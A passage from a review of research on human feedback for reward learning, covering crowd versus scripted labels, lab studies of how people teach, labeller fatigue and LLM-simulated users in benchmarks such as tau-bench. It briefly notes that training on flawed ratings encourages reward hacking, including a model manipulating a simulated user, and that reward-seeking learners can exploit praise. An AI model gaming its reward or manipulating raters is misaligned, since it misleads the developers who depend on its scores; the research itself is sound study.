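Labelling stopped after step 190,000, and the robots trained for another 310,000 steps on fixed reward models. The robots with scripted labels pulled ahead on all three tasks, by far the most on standing.

Metcalf and colleagues think that people run out of useful feedback to give as the robot gets good. Two clips of nearly correct walking look much alike, so a viewer can't reliably pick the better one, but a script can by adding up the rewards. The reward model then learns from people the difference between bad and good, but not between good and very good, which is what the robot needs for the rest of its training. The walking results fit this account, since the crowd matched the script less often in the last two rounds, at about the time the robots began to diverge.

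This explanation fits poorly with the results for standing, the task with the largest gap. Ties on standing became steadily rarer, and by the eighth round people agreed strongly on most pairs. If they could not tell the clips apart, they should have split their votes or called more ties. Across all three tasks, Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Metcalf and colleagues themselves say these figures suggest the choices became easier during training, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the choices became harder.

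Individual carelessness can't explain the gap on clear-cut pairs either. If each of 50 people independently gave the wrong answer 20% of the time, the majority would fail to pick the right one on only about two pairs in a million. The gap that remains after a vote of 50 people therefore reflects something most of them share. They may all have misread the clips in the same way, or wanted something from a standing robot that the official reward does not measure.

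Ending the labelling partway through training probably widened the gap between the crowd-trained and script-trained robots. In 2017, systems that received all their labels at the start learned only part of the goal, because nobody could correct their later behaviour. A small error shared by the whole crowd could do little harm while new labels kept arriving, then grow once the robot was training against a fixed reward model. But the scripted labels also stopped at step 190,000, and those robots did fine. Having the crowd label until step 500,000 would show how much of the gap comes from stopping.

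Despite the gap, Metcalf and colleagues conclude that scripted labels are good enough for developing methods and for testing which parts of a method matter. They are more worried about final performance, where results from a script may not carry over to people. Their data do not establish that scripted labels are good enough for development. During development, researchers mostly use a script to choose between methods, so it can overstate how well every method works as long as it ranks them correctly. Metcalf and colleagues used only one method to train robots from labels, so they could not check the ranking.

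### Does the better method stay better?

Some newer studies compare two methods with both scripted and human teachers. Before asking a teacher any questions, Muslimani and Taylor train the reward model on examples of random behaviour marked with the lowest possible score, which gives it some initial information about bad behaviour. With scripted teachers, this significantly improved learning in 23 of 36 combinations of method and task, and never significantly harmed it. With human teachers, their method beat PEBBLE on both tasks they tried. On one of them, swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart, it did about as well with human teachers as with scripted ones.

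That is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. Twelve of the 16 participants worked in AI or machine learning, and the instructions told them to prefer the clip in which the pole swung higher, which left little room for personal preference. Muslimani and Taylor found no significant differences between groups of participants and take this as a good sign for use by non-experts, but a test with so few people could hardly have detected any. On the simpler of the two tasks, which had seven participants, people from outside computer science trained systems that averaged 328 points, compared with 642 for the others, and even that difference was not significant.

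*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses ratings instead of comparisons. Its method, R4, takes one clip from each rating class, ranks the clips by the reward model's predicted totals, and adjusts the model to bring these ranks closer to the person's ratings. R4 needs only the order of the ratings, so people can use scales with different numbers of grades. The eight participants' scales ranged from four grades to twelve. With their ratings, R4 clearly beat an older rating method. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, it averaged 1,410 points against 724.

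Kharyal and colleagues also compared human ratings with simulated ones and found only a small gap in favour of the simulation. They plot this comparison for one task, in which a robot arm reaches for a target. The setting was also easier than that of the walker experiment. Participants rated a fixed set of clips recorded while a robot learned the task, so the clips ranged from poor attempts to good ones. They never judged new behaviour from the robot that later learned from their ratings. A problem like the one at the end of the walker experiment would be hard to see in this design, because there were no later rounds in which people's labels could get worse.

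*Residual Reward Models* introduces a method that starts from a rough hand-written reward and uses people's answers to correct it. With 400 answers from five volunteers on a window-opening task, the method learned faster than PEBBLE and succeeded more often, as it had with scripted teachers on other tasks.

In all three cases, the method that did better with a scripted teacher also did better with people. This weakly supports Metcalf and colleagues' conclusion about development. In each case, a method's inventors compared it with one older method, using between five and 16 people, and a paper whose method had failed with people would have been harder to publish. Two of the three methods get part of their information from sources other than the labels, which should make them less sensitive to who is labelling. A method that extracts more information from each answer would be a harder test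 of that conclusion.

### Mistake or preference?

Except in the window task, which measured whether the window opened, these experiments score the human-taught robot by the official reward, the same reward the scripted teacher uses to choose its labels. This favours the script, because a human-taught robot loses points wherever its teachers' idea of a good performance differs from the benchmark designer's, even if it has learned exactly what they wanted.

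The walking task shows how arbitrary a scripted teacher's reward function can be. The official reward multiplies a posture score by a speed score, which reaches its maximum at 1 metre per second and stays there at higher speeds. A sprinting robot therefore earns as much as a walking one, and a robot standing still earns a sixth of the maximum. *Residual Reward Models* gave the language model GPT-5 the task's code without the official reward and asked it to write one. GPT-5's version gives half the maximum reward for standing still and penalises anything faster than 1 metre per second. Scripted teachers built on these two functions would disagree about many pairs of clips without either being mistaken.

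The walker trained on the crowd's feedback ran, with both feet off the ground at once, which the official reward did not penalize. Metcalf and colleagues wondered whether the robots trained to walk and to run had swapped gaits.

When a person's label differs from the scripted teacher's, it helps to ask whether they would change their answer if they saw the clip again, more slowly or from another angle. If they would, the label was a slip or a misperception, and so an error by their own standard. The best evidence that people would sometimes keep their answer comes from the window task, where most volunteers preferred the lower-scoring clip in one kind of comparison. They are very unlikely to have overlooked the scores, which were on the screen. The paper describes only that kind of comparison, so it is unknown how often volunteers preferred the lower-scoring clip over the whole session.

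Participants in the R4 study often gave different ratings to clips with similar official scores. Kharyal and colleagues think this reflects preferences that the official reward leaves out, which may be true, but inconsistent rating would produce the same pattern. Having people rate some clips twice would help distinguish the two explanations.

People can also share the script's goal and still judge differently. Suppose two delivery vans have each driven for a minute at the same cost and neither has arrived, but one is heading towards its destination and the other away from it. The vans score equally under a script that adds up the rewards so far. Most people would choose the first van, because they judge how good its decisions were. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compares two rules for modelling people's choices in a simulated delivery task. One adds up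 reward, and the other measures regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. With few labels, the system that assumed regret learned a near-optimal policy more often. With enough labels, both rules produced one. The Enduro labellers who rewarded progress towards overtaking may have been judging in the same way. Counting such answers as errors would discard good information about a shared goal.

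Whether the official reward or the labeller's preference should take priority depends on the job. A factory that wants a part placed within a few centimetres of a mark sets the standard, so a labeller who prefers a graceful movement that misses the mark is wrong. The 2017 contractors were likewise paid to apply someone else's criteria. If the robot is for the labeller's own home, the official reward is only a guess at what the labeller wants, and it should change when it conflicts with the labeller's preferences.

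For the standing walker, the missing evidence would be easy to collect. Under the formula for the standing part of the walking reward, a robot that holds its torso upright but 30 centimetres too low scores 0.67. A robot averaging 0.61 might therefore be one that many viewers would accept as standing, or one that keeps falling over. Metcalf and colleagues had a crowd available but scored the finished robots only by the official reward. They could have asked 50 people to compare the two standing robots side by side. If the viewers had preferred the robot trained by the script, the crowd's labels would have been a poor guide to what people wanted. If they had preferred the robot trained on the crowd's labels, its low score would have reflected a fault in the official reward.

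## What laboratory studies show about people as teachers

Researchers have watched people teach in small, controlled tasks to learn why their labels differ from a simulated user's. The learner is often a cartoon character, such as a dog walking past a garden or an elf crossing a field full of holes. The researchers set the goal, so odd feedback is unlikely to come from a teacher who wanted something else.

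### Praise as a comment

A standard reinforcement learner tries to collect as much reward as it can. In *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested whether people give feedback with such a learner in mind. They asked 39 online participants to teach cartoon dogs on a nine-tile board to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. After each step, the participant moved a slider that ranged from an electric shock to a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

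Fifteen participants mostly rewarded the right steps and punished the wrong ones. A dog maximizing its reward under this feedback would never enter the house. It would keep taking three steps along the path and cutting back through the garden to the start. On the researchers' scale, praise counts as +0.5 and a scolding as −0.5, so each lap earns +1 from four praised steps (including the one out of the garden) and two scolded ones. Another 16 participants rewarded any step that stayed on the path, even one away from the house, so their dog could gain reward by pacing back and forth.

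Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that a reward-seeking dog could exploit. They are unlikely to have expected the scoldings to deter it, since 35 of them thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. Ho and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 80 people. Half used a slider with only physical consequences, from a shock to a biscuit, and half used one with only words. The result was almost the same in both groups.

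*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier experiment in which 37 people trained a single dog over eight game days. The dog ignored their feedback and followed a script in which it gradually learned the route, walked it perfectly on days six and seven, and made a lap through the garden on day eight. Twenty-four of the 37 still gave that lap positive feedback in total. Participants judged the dog's ability very accurately from day to day, with an average correlation of 0.93, but all of them thought it responded at least somewhat to their feedback.

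These teachers were telling the dog which steps were right and expected it to understand. Adding up such comments and maximising the total misinterprets them. Scoring each step by regret, or how far it falls short of the best available step, avoids this problem. A correct step then scores zero and a wrong one scores below zero, so a lap of the garden can never raise the total. The hearts on Meta's assistant are easy to misinterpret in the same way.

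### The same step, praised and punished

People's feedback on a step also depends on what the learner did before. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, had online workers train a virtual dog for three rounds. In the first two rounds, some dogs walked through forbidden tiles, some avoided them but made a detour, and some took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

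On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the first step of the detour an average of +9.8 if their dog had been walking on the forbidden tiles, −18.3 if it had taken the detour all along, and −10.8 if it had previously done better. A scripted teacher with a fixed reward function would have given the step the same score every time.

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that people grade improvement, and that a standard quantity called the advantage describes how they do it:

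A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the total reward the learner can expect after taking action a in situation s, and V is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual. Suppose the best route is worth 10 points, the detour 6 and trampling 0. Q − V for the detour is then +6 for a dog that always tramples, −4 for one that always takes the best route, and 0 for one that always takes the detour.

The formula predicts the correct sign of people's feedback for the first two dogs but not the third. People gave the third dog clearly negative feedback even though its behavior had not changed. Perhaps they had lost patience after it ignored them for two rounds, an effect the formula does not include.

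MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning method, COACH, on this idea. It uses each piece of feedback to make the latest action more or less likely, and they used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours. But Shah, Halpern and colleagues found that COACH can perform poorly even when the feedback is exactly the advantage (*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, 2021). They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for three kinds of feedback, including the advantage.

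Comparisons offer some protection against a changing standard. If people become stricter and mark both clips down by the same amount, the Bradley-Terry probability does not change. Ratings and thumbs-up lack this protection, so an assistant that improves could earn fewer thumbs-up for the same answer because its users have come to expect answers that good.

### Non-experts teaching a robot arm

Some methods ask people for more than praise. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), people teach a robot one feature at a time. A feature is some aspect of the task that matters to them, such as how close the robot's arm is to a laptop. The teacher drags the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for instance from directly above the laptop to a safe distance away. After learning the features, the robot learns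 how much weight to give each one.

Twelve people from the campus community used a mouse to teach a simulated arm three features: height above the table, distance from the laptop and distance from a person. They gave ten movements for each feature, and the researchers did the same as experts. The non-experts' features were much closer to the experts' than to random ones, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Bobu and colleagues are right not to conclude that the groups taught equally well, because with 12 participants only a large difference would have been significant.

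The gap mattered more when the robot used the features. When the robot lacked only one feature and a non-expert supplied it, the robot learned a better reward function than a method that learned everything at once from expert demonstrations. When non-experts supplied all the features (up to three), that advantage was no longer reliable. Errors that seem harmless individually may add up, so a method can still fail even if each of its parts does well in a user study.

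The setup put the non-experts at a disadvantage, though. The data they were compared against came from an expert moving a real arm, and several participants said that they knew what they wanted to show but could not do it with a mouse. All 12 participants had technical backgrounds, so we can infer little from the study about how the general public would do. Encouragingly, the people who taught all three features better than average were more confident, before they saw any results, that the robot had learned correctly. If that holds in larger groups, a system could ask its teachers how confident they are and rely on their answers.

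### False beliefs about the world

Teachers may also misunderstand the world the robot moves in. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, by Shaheen, West and Zhang, reports a randomised trial in which 211 people were asked to help plan routes for Elfie, an elf who has to fetch a cookie without falling into a hole. Some participants saw dry grass and others saw ice. They then read either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. They never saw Elfie carry out a plan, so they could not check whether the text was true.

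People who read that the ground was stable rated the risk of slipping lower than those who read that it was slippery, by 1.3 standard deviations for the picture of grass and 0.9 for the picture of ice. The two groups' feedback differed by about one standard deviation for both pictures, and people who thought the ground was safe favoured shorter routes along the edges. Shaheen and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on whether participants gave feedback by comparing two routes, dragging a route into a new shape, or placing obstacles that made Elfie stop and plan again.

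If a person wrongly believes that stable ground is slippery, they will take the long way round, and a system that assumes they know the truth will infer that they prefer the longer route. The effect appeared in all three games, so switching from comparisons to corrections probably wouldn't prevent this mistake.

It is less clear how much of the effect came from beliefs. Changes in the rated risk of slipping account for a little over half of the shift in feedback on grass, but only a third on ice. A single answer on a five-point scale is a crude measure of belief, which would make the share due to beliefs look too small. But some participants may have taken the text as a hint. Shaheen and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the ground without telling people which route to choose, yet one version began with "BE CAREFUL!" and the other with "Relax", which sounds a lot like advice.

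### Does labelling tire people?

No study yet seems to have measured fatigue in labelling for reinforcement learning, a gap that Kaufmann and colleagues noted in 2023. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that raters' mood and attention affect preference labels, and propose a pilot study to test this. Existing datasets are little help because they rarely record breaks, workload or how long someone had been working.

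Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that such an effect would not average out like random errors if working conditions pushed many raters in the same direction. For example, raters facing the same deadline may all start to favour the shorter answer because it is quicker to read.

The closest measurements come from other kinds of labelling. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) reports that people labelling conversations began to show signs of fatigue after an hour. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students over a longer period as they labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. The students' agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first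 batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Any two of them gave the same label to about 94% of tweets at first and 68% at the end.

Some of the details suggest fatigue. Two of the students gave longer and longer runs of the same label, as if labelling automatically. The tweets don't seem to have become harder, since agreement varied little with their length or with how clearly they were in Setswana. Working faster doesn't explain the decline either, because the students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady.

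The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. When all three labelled it within a minute, agreement was 0.98, and when they were more than a day apart it was 0.65. In later batches they spread their work over more days, and Abdulmumin and colleagues point out that these batches coincided with coursework deadlines and the end of term. An agreement of 0.98 is remarkably high for tweets whose tone is often ambiguous, so the students may sometimes have sat together and compared labels, although they were supposed to work independently. If they did, the early figures are too high, and part of the decline in agreement came from their starting to work alone.

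The damage from fatigue would depend on its form. If fatigue doubled the rate of random errors from 10% to 20%, the formula for random label flips implies that about 1.8 times as many labels would make up for it. Answering on autopilot is also fairly harmless in comparisons if the program shuffles which clip appears on the left, because someone who always clicks "left" is then answering at random. It does more harm in ratings, where a tired rater who gives everything four stars raises the score of whatever they happen to see late in the day.

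Reward-learning experiments have examined fatigue only briefly. Shaheen and colleagues checked whether feedback changed over a three-game session, which lasted 25 minutes on average. Feedback shifted by 0.17 standard deviations between the first and third games on ice, but did not change significantly on grass. They could not tell whether the shift came from people tiring or learning.

The same ambiguity affects an older observation, that people give less feedback as training goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues note that trainers may be getting tired, or may see less need to praise a pupil that has learned its task. In the eight-day experiment by Ho and colleagues, rewards for correct steps fell from day three, as the dog was improving. Having the dog forget a step it had mastered could separate the two explanations. A tired teacher would probably go on giving little feedback, while one who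 had been weaning the dog off rewards should start rewarding the step again as the dog relearned it.

### Standards that move

People may also work out what they want by judging examples, which is called criteria drift. Someone who has read 50 answers from an assistant may start to mind a habit they hadn't noticed in the first ten. In their survey, Kaufmann and colleagues cite psychological research that contradicts the usual assumption that preferences are stable. People often construct their preferences while answering, and those preferences can change over time and depend on how they are asked.

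Criteria drift and fatigue both make people's late labels disagree with their early ones, but the two problems call for opposite remedies. The late labels should count for more if people have learned what to look for, and the early labels should if people are worn out. A researcher can't tell from the disagreement alone which labels to favor.

The Setswana tweets show how hard it is to tell fatigue from differing standards. Most disagreements were between "negative" and "neutral", and these became more common in later batches. Tired students would produce this pattern, but so would alert students who had each settled on a slightly different boundary between the two labels.

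A simple check would be to show each person some of the same pairs at the start and end of a session. Changed answers that cancel out overall would suggest carelessness. If most of the changes favoured the same quality, such as brevity, the standard would have moved. The experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues is good evidence that standards depend on the learner's recent behaviour, but it compared different groups and did not follow anyone's judgement over time.

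### Teaching people to fit the formula

Most researchers respond to such findings by trying to improve the model of the teacher, but Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how the teacher chooses. Their participants compared routes in a delivery game in which each move lost 1 point, a coin earned 1 and reaching the destination earned 50. The researchers wanted participants to choose between routes based on either the total points collected or regret.

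Researchers tried three interventions. The first showed people each route's total points or regret, which is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the true reward. The second taught people to calculate that figure themselves. The third changed only the question, replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to direct people towards total points, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to direct them towards regret.

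| Intervention | Intended rule | People (intervention / control) | Did choices move towards the rule? | Did the system learn better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | Total points | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach the rule | Total points | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach the rule, then change the game | Total points | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
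| | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Reword the question | Total points | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

These results are promising for such simple interventions, especially the reworded question. But in two cases in the table, the effect on people's choices did not match the effect on the system's learning. People taught to choose by total points did so, but the system learned less from their choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the rule itself, because several different reward functions can fit choices made under it. In the new game, teaching regret did not measurably change people's choices, yet the system learned better from them. With ten people per group, some of this may be chance.

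Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the regret training failed to carry over because participants were exhausted. They had learned to calculate regret and then had to learn a second game, and they reported more trouble focusing than the group taught to add up points. This is the closest any of these studies comes to linking fatigue with preference labels, but the evidence is self-reported. Training also had less room to improve people's choices, because untrained people's choices already fitted the regret rule fairly well.

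Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. Their experiments cannot test this because the participants had no preferences of their own in the game. Everyone had learned the same point values, so a choice that followed the rule was a more accurate report of those values. Someone judging a chat assistant has no point values to consult. If asked which answer reflects better decision-making, they may grade the assistant's reasoning instead of choosing the answer they like. A system trained on those labels would fit the formula better but might suit the person less.

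Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where each route left the vehicle. The significant change was towards regret, which was not the rule the researchers were aiming for.

Teaching people accurate facts is safer than teaching them a criterion, because the criterion may not be theirs. When Elfie's helpers learn that the ground is stable, they still want the cookie, and their choices become a better guide to what they want. To check whether teaching a criterion causes a problem, researchers could use a task where people have their own goals, and train one system on labels from before the lesson and another on labels from after it. The same people would then choose between the two systems without knowing which is which.

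It may also help to ask people more than one kind of question. In a lottery example from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, comparing total points shows that winning is better than losing, while comparing regret shows that buying the ticket was a mistake. A system with both kinds of answer would model the person's preferences better than a system with only one.

### What a user study leaves out

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the goal. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only whether people could teach features they had been told about. At home, someone who dislikes how a robot moves must first work out what is bothering them, which may be as vague as discomfort.

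The researchers also screened their participants. Ho and colleagues required people to answer questions about the task correctly before starting. Shaheen and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a comprehension check three times, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in most of their experiments, replaced participants who misunderstood the task or paid too little attention. Screening is good practice for studying how people teach, but a product also has to learn from users who skip the instructions.

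The sessions were short and the tasks were new. Participants judged 24 steps taken by cartoon dogs, or up to 50 pairs of delivery routes. A new game can hold most people's attention for that long, especially when they are earning money or course credit. A loss of interest that takes months to develop would not appear in sessions this short.

Finally, participants in the dog experiment had to respond after every step, because the program waited until they did. They could leave the slider in the middle, at "doing nothing", but only about one response in ten was close to that point. Users of Meta's assistant don't have to respond, and they nearly always ignore the heart.

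## Users played by language models compared with people

A scripted teacher only scores behaviour, but an LLM-simulated user can also hold a conversation. It writes the user's messages and rates the assistant, though researchers sometimes use a different model for each task. Errors in the two tasks have different effects.

A simulated user's messages determine which situations the assistant encounters. If simulated customers always give their order number at the start, an assistant in training never learns to ask for it. In a test, the same customers make the assistant look better than it is, because they supply information it should have had to ask for. The simulated user's ratings determine what counts as success. A rater that overvalues long answers will rank long-winded assistants too high in a test, and will make an assistant long-winded if its ratings are used for training. Rating errors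 do more harm in training because they encourage reward hacking, which could include manipulating the simulated user.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) uses one model to both play the user and rate the assistant. Assistants trained on its ratings met more of a benchmark's requirements than assistants trained on a separate judge's ratings, and training them took less computation. But if the model misrepresents what users want, the same error could affect both the simulated user's behavior and the ratings.

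### Simulated annotators in 2023

Early work on chat assistants simulated only the rating of answers. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced crowdworkers with language models such as GPT-4, which chose between two answers to a request at about a fiftieth of the cost. It created 13 simulated annotators by varying the model and its instructions, then flipped a quarter of the training labels at random.

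Adding noise by flipping some of the simulated labels helped reproduce an effect seen with human labels. As a system trains against a reward model fitted to people's choices, people like its answers more up to a point, then less. A single GPT-4 judge without added noise never produced this decline, so researchers who relied on it would have trained their systems for too long.

Dubois and colleagues compared their simulated annotators with 16 paid crowdworkers, selected from 34 because they agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of test items. Before the flips, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowdworker.

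Dubois and colleagues trained and evaluated models with several methods twice, once using simulated labels and judges and once using human ones. They also had both kinds of judge assess existing models such as GPT-4. The two rankings of the systems were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means the same order, but the win rates against a fixed reference model differed. GPT-4 won 79% of comparisons with simulated judges and 70% with people. A model trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, won 47% in simulation and 55% with people.

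That 55% came from a model trained on human labels. When Dubois and colleagues showed crowdworkers the PPO model trained on simulated labels, its win rate was only 43%, about the same as the 44% for the model before this training. With simulated judges, the win rate had risen from 37% to 47%. The simulation still correctly ranked PPO above the other training methods that were also tried with people.

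Noise in the simulated judgments made the simulation more realistic for comparing methods but worse for training. Training on the single, consistent GPT-4 judge worked better, and people preferred the resulting model's answers in 50% of comparisons.

### Human and simulated customers

The τ-bench study by Zhou and colleagues tests both jobs. In it, 451 people played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, with three human conversations per task, and 31 language models played the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the assistant throughout.

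Zhou and colleagues devised the User-Sim Index to summarise how closely a simulator resembles people. The index is the plain average of six scores, each from 0 to 100. The table shows the scores for DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the 31 simulators, and for people compared with other people.

| Part | What it compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness and variety of messages | 87.4 | 45.1 |
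| Information pattern | How much customers reveal, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | Questions, doubts and objections | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations and changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Task outcomes | How often the assistant succeeds on easier and harder tasks | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings | Answers to a survey about the conversation | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| **User-Sim Index** | Average of the six | **92.7** | **76.0** |

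The first four parts combine scores for individual habits, such as the share of messages that are polite. If a habit has rate M among simulated users and H among people, its score is

100 × 2 × (the smaller of M and H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, for a score of 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, for a score of 7. The task-outcome score is 100 minus the average gap in success rates, measured in percentage points. The rating score is 100 minus the average gap in survey answers, measured as a percentage of the scale.

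More capable models were not reliably better at playing users. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. The index is approximate, especially for reactions to errors, because a program counts words such as "frustrated" without checking whether the assistant made a mistake.

Simulated customers tended to be too cooperative and to reveal everything early. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. The human participant typed a bare name and postcode when asked, had trouble being identified, and took eight turns. GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences, volunteered that it did not have the order number, and finished in three turns. When a conversation went badly, people were more likely to complain, while GPT-4o often politely suggested an alternative.

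This made the task easier for the assistant, which succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The assistant succeeded more often with most general-purpose models playing the customer than it did with people. Its success rates were lower with the four models specially trained to imitate users or human conversation, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' difficulty following the scripts.

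The simulated ratings were also too generous, but not on every question. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants and overestimated how human-like the assistant seemed by 55% of the scale. Its overall score was too high by 18% of the scale. But it rated task completion slightly lower than people did, so subtracting a fixed amount from all its ratings would not correct them.

The 63.6% and 77.8% success rates are the shares of conversations that passed τ-bench's automatic check. Participants considered the conversation successful in 71% of the cases that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in a third of those that passed. Customers may overlook a mistake in the company's database, so their opinion is not always right either. Still, the 14-point gap does not measure how many more customers would have been satisfied.

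### People who are also acting

The researchers paid participants to play customers, so the study does not measure real use. No one would miss a flight or lose a refund if the assistant failed. A language model also screened the conversations, and the researchers kept only those in which participants had played their part well enough. A real company has to serve careless customers too, so the gap between simulated and real customers may be larger than this study found.

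In medical training, privacy restrictions make conversations with real patients hard to obtain, so *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares patients played by language models with patients played by human actors.

Results also depend on who takes part. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria 18 of the retail tasks, chosen so that the assistant's average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. The rate was 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A simulator that seems accurate for one group can therefore overestimate how well the assistant works for another.

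Seshadri and colleagues classed a task as hardest if all five attempts with simulated customers failed. People succeeded 31% of the time on these tasks, and the researchers conclude that simulation underestimates success on difficult tasks. The way they chose the tasks explains part of the difference, because five attempts at a task with a true success rate of 30% will all fail about one time in six.

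The choice of simulator also affects the measured success rate. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the same assistant's success rate rose from 67% to 76% when a different model played the customer. That difference is large enough that a change of simulator between tests could be mistaken for an improvement in the assistant.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people to see who was at fault. They blamed the assistant alone for 49% of the failures with simulated users but only 24% of those with people. In most of the failed conversations with people, the customer caused the failure, for example by misunderstanding the task or doing only part of it. Developers who study only simulated failures may therefore miss the need to help confused users.

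### Coding and writing for real users

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, May 2026) avoids paid actors by using WildChat, a large collection of conversations between chatbots and people pursuing their own purposes. The study took 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. A language model worked out what each user wanted, and 24 simulators then pursued the same goals with a new assistant.

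Another language model described how each user made requests, gave background and responded to answers. A program sorted the descriptions into 500 groups of similar behaviour and compared the share of real users who fell into each group with the share of simulated users who did. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the difference between the two sets of shares and is 0 when they are identical.

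Two sets of real users differed from each other by only 0.03 on coding and 0.02 on writing, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest simulator on coding, differed from real users by 0.25 and 0.47. The descriptions differed so consistently that, for every simulator, a simple classifier could tell real users from simulated ones at least 91% of the time.

When Gemini 3.1 Pro played users on coding tasks, it asked for alternatives and rejected solutions the way people do. But it didn't reproduce their terse, businesslike commands, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that real users seldom express. The excessive politeness found in the customer-service study therefore also appears when simulated users are compared with people who were not playing a role.

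However, some of the gap may come from the real and simulated users having different assistants. The real users talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, mostly in 2023 and early 2024, while the simulated ones talked to a 2026 model. People write differently when an assistant keeps getting things wrong. The comparison between two sets of real users does not account for this, because both used the older models.

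Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation reduced the divergence slightly, from 0.246 to 0.226 on coding and from 0.466 to 0.459 on writing. Mixing similar simulators did not help. Many of the 24 simulators are similar, so testing an assistant with five of them may largely repeat the same test.

A simulator's realism also depends on the task. One trained simulator, humanlm-opinion, ranked last of 31 simulators in the customer-service study, with an index of 46.9. On coding tasks, Mehri and colleagues found that it matched real users about as closely as Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

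### Simulating particular people

Simulated users do better when they are based on individuals. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 crowdworkers used nine assistants for maths tutoring or document writing. The workers chose a maths problem or a topic that interested them and rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played each worker in a new conversation with the same assistant and also rated the result.

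When GPT-4o played the user in tutoring with only basic information about the task, its messages averaged about 90 words, compared with 16 for people. Dou and colleagues then gave it a profile of each worker, based on that worker's real conversation. Profiles could include how the person wrote, how they gave feedback, what maths they already understood or what kind of document they wanted. The messages became much shorter, and the rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with $5 or more for a human one.

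This is the best evidence here in favour of simulated users. Zhou and colleagues had less success when they tried to fix their simulators with better instructions. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. The model became less polite and held back more information, as intended, but it expressed doubt roughly twice as often as people did, and its User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. A general instruction may push every simulated user in the same direction, whereas individual profiles preserve the differences between people.

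One drawback of the profiles is that a person must talk to an assistant before a model can write one. The profiles may also reveal part of the result the simulation is meant to predict, because a profile that describes a student as struggling with a concept could reflect how badly the assistant explained it. Dou and colleagues later used the profiles to rank 18 assistants, including newer ones such as GPT-5, but did not check that ranking with people.

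The correlations also describe averages. Each is based on 27 points, one per assistant for each of three difficulty levels or document types. Individual opinions vary much more. Two workers who wrote about the same topic with the same assistant gave it different ratings 79% of the time. In the writing task, people rated the assistants about equally except for two weak ones, so some of the agreement may come from spotting those two.

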